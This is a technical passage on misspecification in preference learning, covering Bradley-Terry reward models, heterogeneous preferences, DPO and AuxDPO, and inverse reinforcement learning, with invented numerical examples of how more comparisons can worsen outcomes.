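*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that training such a reward model is logistic regression on reward differences. If the reward is linear in some features of the response, the reward model is a linear classifier. Its input is the difference between the two responses' features, and its label is which response people preferred. It can therefore fail in any of the ways that linear classifiers can.

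The one-weight problem can be restated for a reward model. Like the original, this example is not from a paper. The reward is a weight w times the number of sentences. In 99% of comparisons, one answer is a single sentence longer than the other, and people prefer the longer one in 80 of every 99 such cases. In the remaining 1%, one answer is a hundred sentences longer, and people always prefer the shorter one. Logistic regression gives w the same sign as least squares would, so the error follows the earlier curve for rare examples at a distance of 100. That curve matches the original one up to a hundred examples and then rises more slowly. The reward model mispredicts 26% of new choices after seven comparisons, 58% after a hundred and 80% in the limit.

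This failure and the length example from the over-optimisation experiments both involve answers that are far too long. In the length example, the training data contain no such answers, and the reward model extrapolates badly to them. The failure here occurs even though the training data include them, because a straight line can fit them only by getting ordinary pairs wrong. Adding a squared-length term to the reward could remove this conflict.

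With more comparisons, the learned weight w converges to a wrong value, about −0.008, but the predictions do not become extreme. The reward model gives the longer of two ordinary answers a 49.8% chance of winning, when the true figure is 81%. How much harm this does depends on how a policy uses the reward. Best-of-N uses only the ranking, so it would always pick the shortest answer. A policy trained with a strong penalty on divergence would hardly change, because the rewards of ordinary answers differ so little.

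People's preferences can also depart from the Bradley-Terry model in ways that no choice of features will fix. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) gives two examples. Preferences can be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, which no single reward can reproduce. They can also differ between people. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) concludes that when they do, standard RLHF cannot find the policy with the highest average reward, because anonymous comparisons do not contain enough information to recover that average.

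More preference comparisons can lead a system to choose a worse answer more often. Suppose 70% of users value answer A one unit above B, and the other 30% value B four units above A. On average, B is better by 0.5 units. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the first group chooses A 73% of the time and the second group 2% of the time, so A wins 51.7% of all comparisons. A system that offers whichever answer won more often picks A 51.7% of the time after one comparison and about 86% of the time after a thousand, approaching 100% as comparisons increase. Compared with always offering B, its expected loss of average reward rises from 0.26 to 0.43 and then towards 0.50.

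This is a true decline, even though the reward model can represent the overall choice frequencies exactly and predicts individual choices increasingly well. Predicting choices is a different objective from maximising average reward, much as the earlier mail filter's loss weighted mistakes differently from the error count. Anyone who thinks the majority should decide would call the same curve an improvement.

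The reward that a Bradley-Terry fit converges to can also be meaningful when the model is wrong. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) shows that, if preferred and rejected responses satisfy an independence condition, the fitted reward measures, on a log scale, how much more common a response is among the preferred ones than among the rejected ones. Whether this is a good target depends on what the policy is for.

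### Training the policy directly on comparisons

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model. It treats β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) as the reward of response y, where π(y) and π₀(y) are the probabilities of y under the new and initial policies, and β controls how far the new policy may move from the initial one. It then fits the policy to the comparisons with the logistic loss.

Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show that direct preference optimisation (DPO) can fail even with unlimited comparisons from people who follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. A policy with limited parameters can express only some rewards, and the true reward may not be among them. DPO then converges to the expressible reward whose choice probabilities have the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the true ones, weighted by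 how often each pair occurs in the data. White's theory of misspecified likelihood describes the same kind of limit.

Their example has three responses with true rewards 2, 3 and 1. The initial policy picks each a third of the time, for an average reward of 2. One parameter θ sets the new probabilities in the proportions e^θ : e^−θ : 1, so raising θ makes the first response more likely and the second, which is the best, less likely. If nearly all comparisons are between the first and third responses, DPO raises θ because the first usually wins. With β = 10 and only comparisons of this kind, θ is 0.1 and the average reward falls to 1.97. If most comparisons were between the first and second responses, θ would be negative and the policy would improve.

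Gopalan and colleagues vary the mix of pairs and keep the data unlimited. We can instead fix the mix and vary the number of comparisons, with 80% between the first and third responses and 10% for each of the other pairs. The sign of θ then depends on a weighted vote. The vote gives the right direction 38% of the time after one comparison, and never with unlimited comparisons. If each fit moved the policy by the same small step, the expected reward would therefore be higher after one comparison than after unlimited ones. In practice the step size also varies with the data, so this result concerns only the direction.

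Their remedy, AuxDPO, gives the fit extra variables that can absorb the part of the reward the policy cannot express. This resembles enlarging the hypothesis class. They trained three language models on one set of preferences and tested them on others. On one benchmark, DPO lowered the smallest model's accuracy by 8% relative to the initial policy, while AuxDPO raised it by 18%. Since the training and test data came from different sources, negative transfer may have contributed to the drop.

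Gopalan and colleagues add that RLHF with a separate reward model would have raised the average reward in the three-response problem, provided that model had learned the reward accurately. The answer-length example shows that much depends on this condition. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) describes the favourable case, in which both methods find the optimal policy with unlimited data if the reward model can represent the true reward and the policy class contains that policy.

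### Wrong limits and actual declines

Much of the literature on inferring people's preferences from their behaviour shows that a wrong model of people leads to wrong inferences. This work seldom examines whether the inferences were better with less data.

Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from observed behaviour, is an example. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how far people's behaviour can depart from the assumed model before the inferred reward becomes faulty. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) summarises the result, a model in which people always act optimally tolerates no departure, while one in which they choose better options more often, but not always, tolerates quite a range. Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*,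 proved that small, maliciously chosen biases in behaviour can cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. Under assumptions they consider reasonable, however, the error in the reward grows only in proportion to the error in the model.

In the worst cases, the learner moves towards the opposite of the truth. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) describes a shopper who has no way to judge a cheaper package on its merits. A robot that does not know this concludes that the shopper values flashy packaging. If the robot is wrong enough about which options a person had, the person's choice can be the worst, under the true reward, of the options the robot thinks were available. Repeated choices of this kind should make the robot steadily more certain of the wrong reward. However, this argument covers only the direction of each update, and deriving a learning curve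 would also require a starting belief and a measure of performance.

Several experiments come close to the question without answering it:

- In *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (2020), a learner with the wrong model of the demonstrator watched 181 demonstrations, which barely raised its probability for the true reward above 4%. It failed to learn, which is different from getting worse.
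- Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, simulated a robot that infers its owner's preferences from orders. If its model lacks features that the owner cares about, it can do worse than a robot that simply obeys. The comparison is with obedience, so it does not establish that the robot did better after fewer orders.
- Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, fitted linear models to 5 to 50 choices by simulated people, some of whom decided by if-then rules. At best, active learning reached the best linear model, which still had a relatively high error.
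- *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) reports policies whose performance plunged while the reward model's test accuracy stayed high. The cause there was added noise in the stated preferences, not a larger number of them.

No published experiment seems to show a learned reward, or a policy trained on it, getting worse with more comparisons from one fixed source. The declines above come from calculations on small invented problems.

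The 2026 experiment with up to 300,000 comparisons is the closest to a direct test, and its performance curves rise with more data, but its design makes a rise more likely. A single gold model supplied all the labels, so there were no disagreements between people, and the noisy labels followed the Bradley-Terry model by construction. Aouad and colleagues also used the gold scores to choose the best N for each reward model, which hides any harm from optimising too far. They name human preferences and actual policy training as next steps.

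A better test would train the same reward model on random subsets of different sizes from a large collection of human comparisons, keeping the mix of pairs and the amount of optimisation constant. It would score the resulting policies with new human ratings and average the scores over many subsets of each size. A decline would be most likely to show up if the reward model had few parameters or the annotators disagreed strongly.
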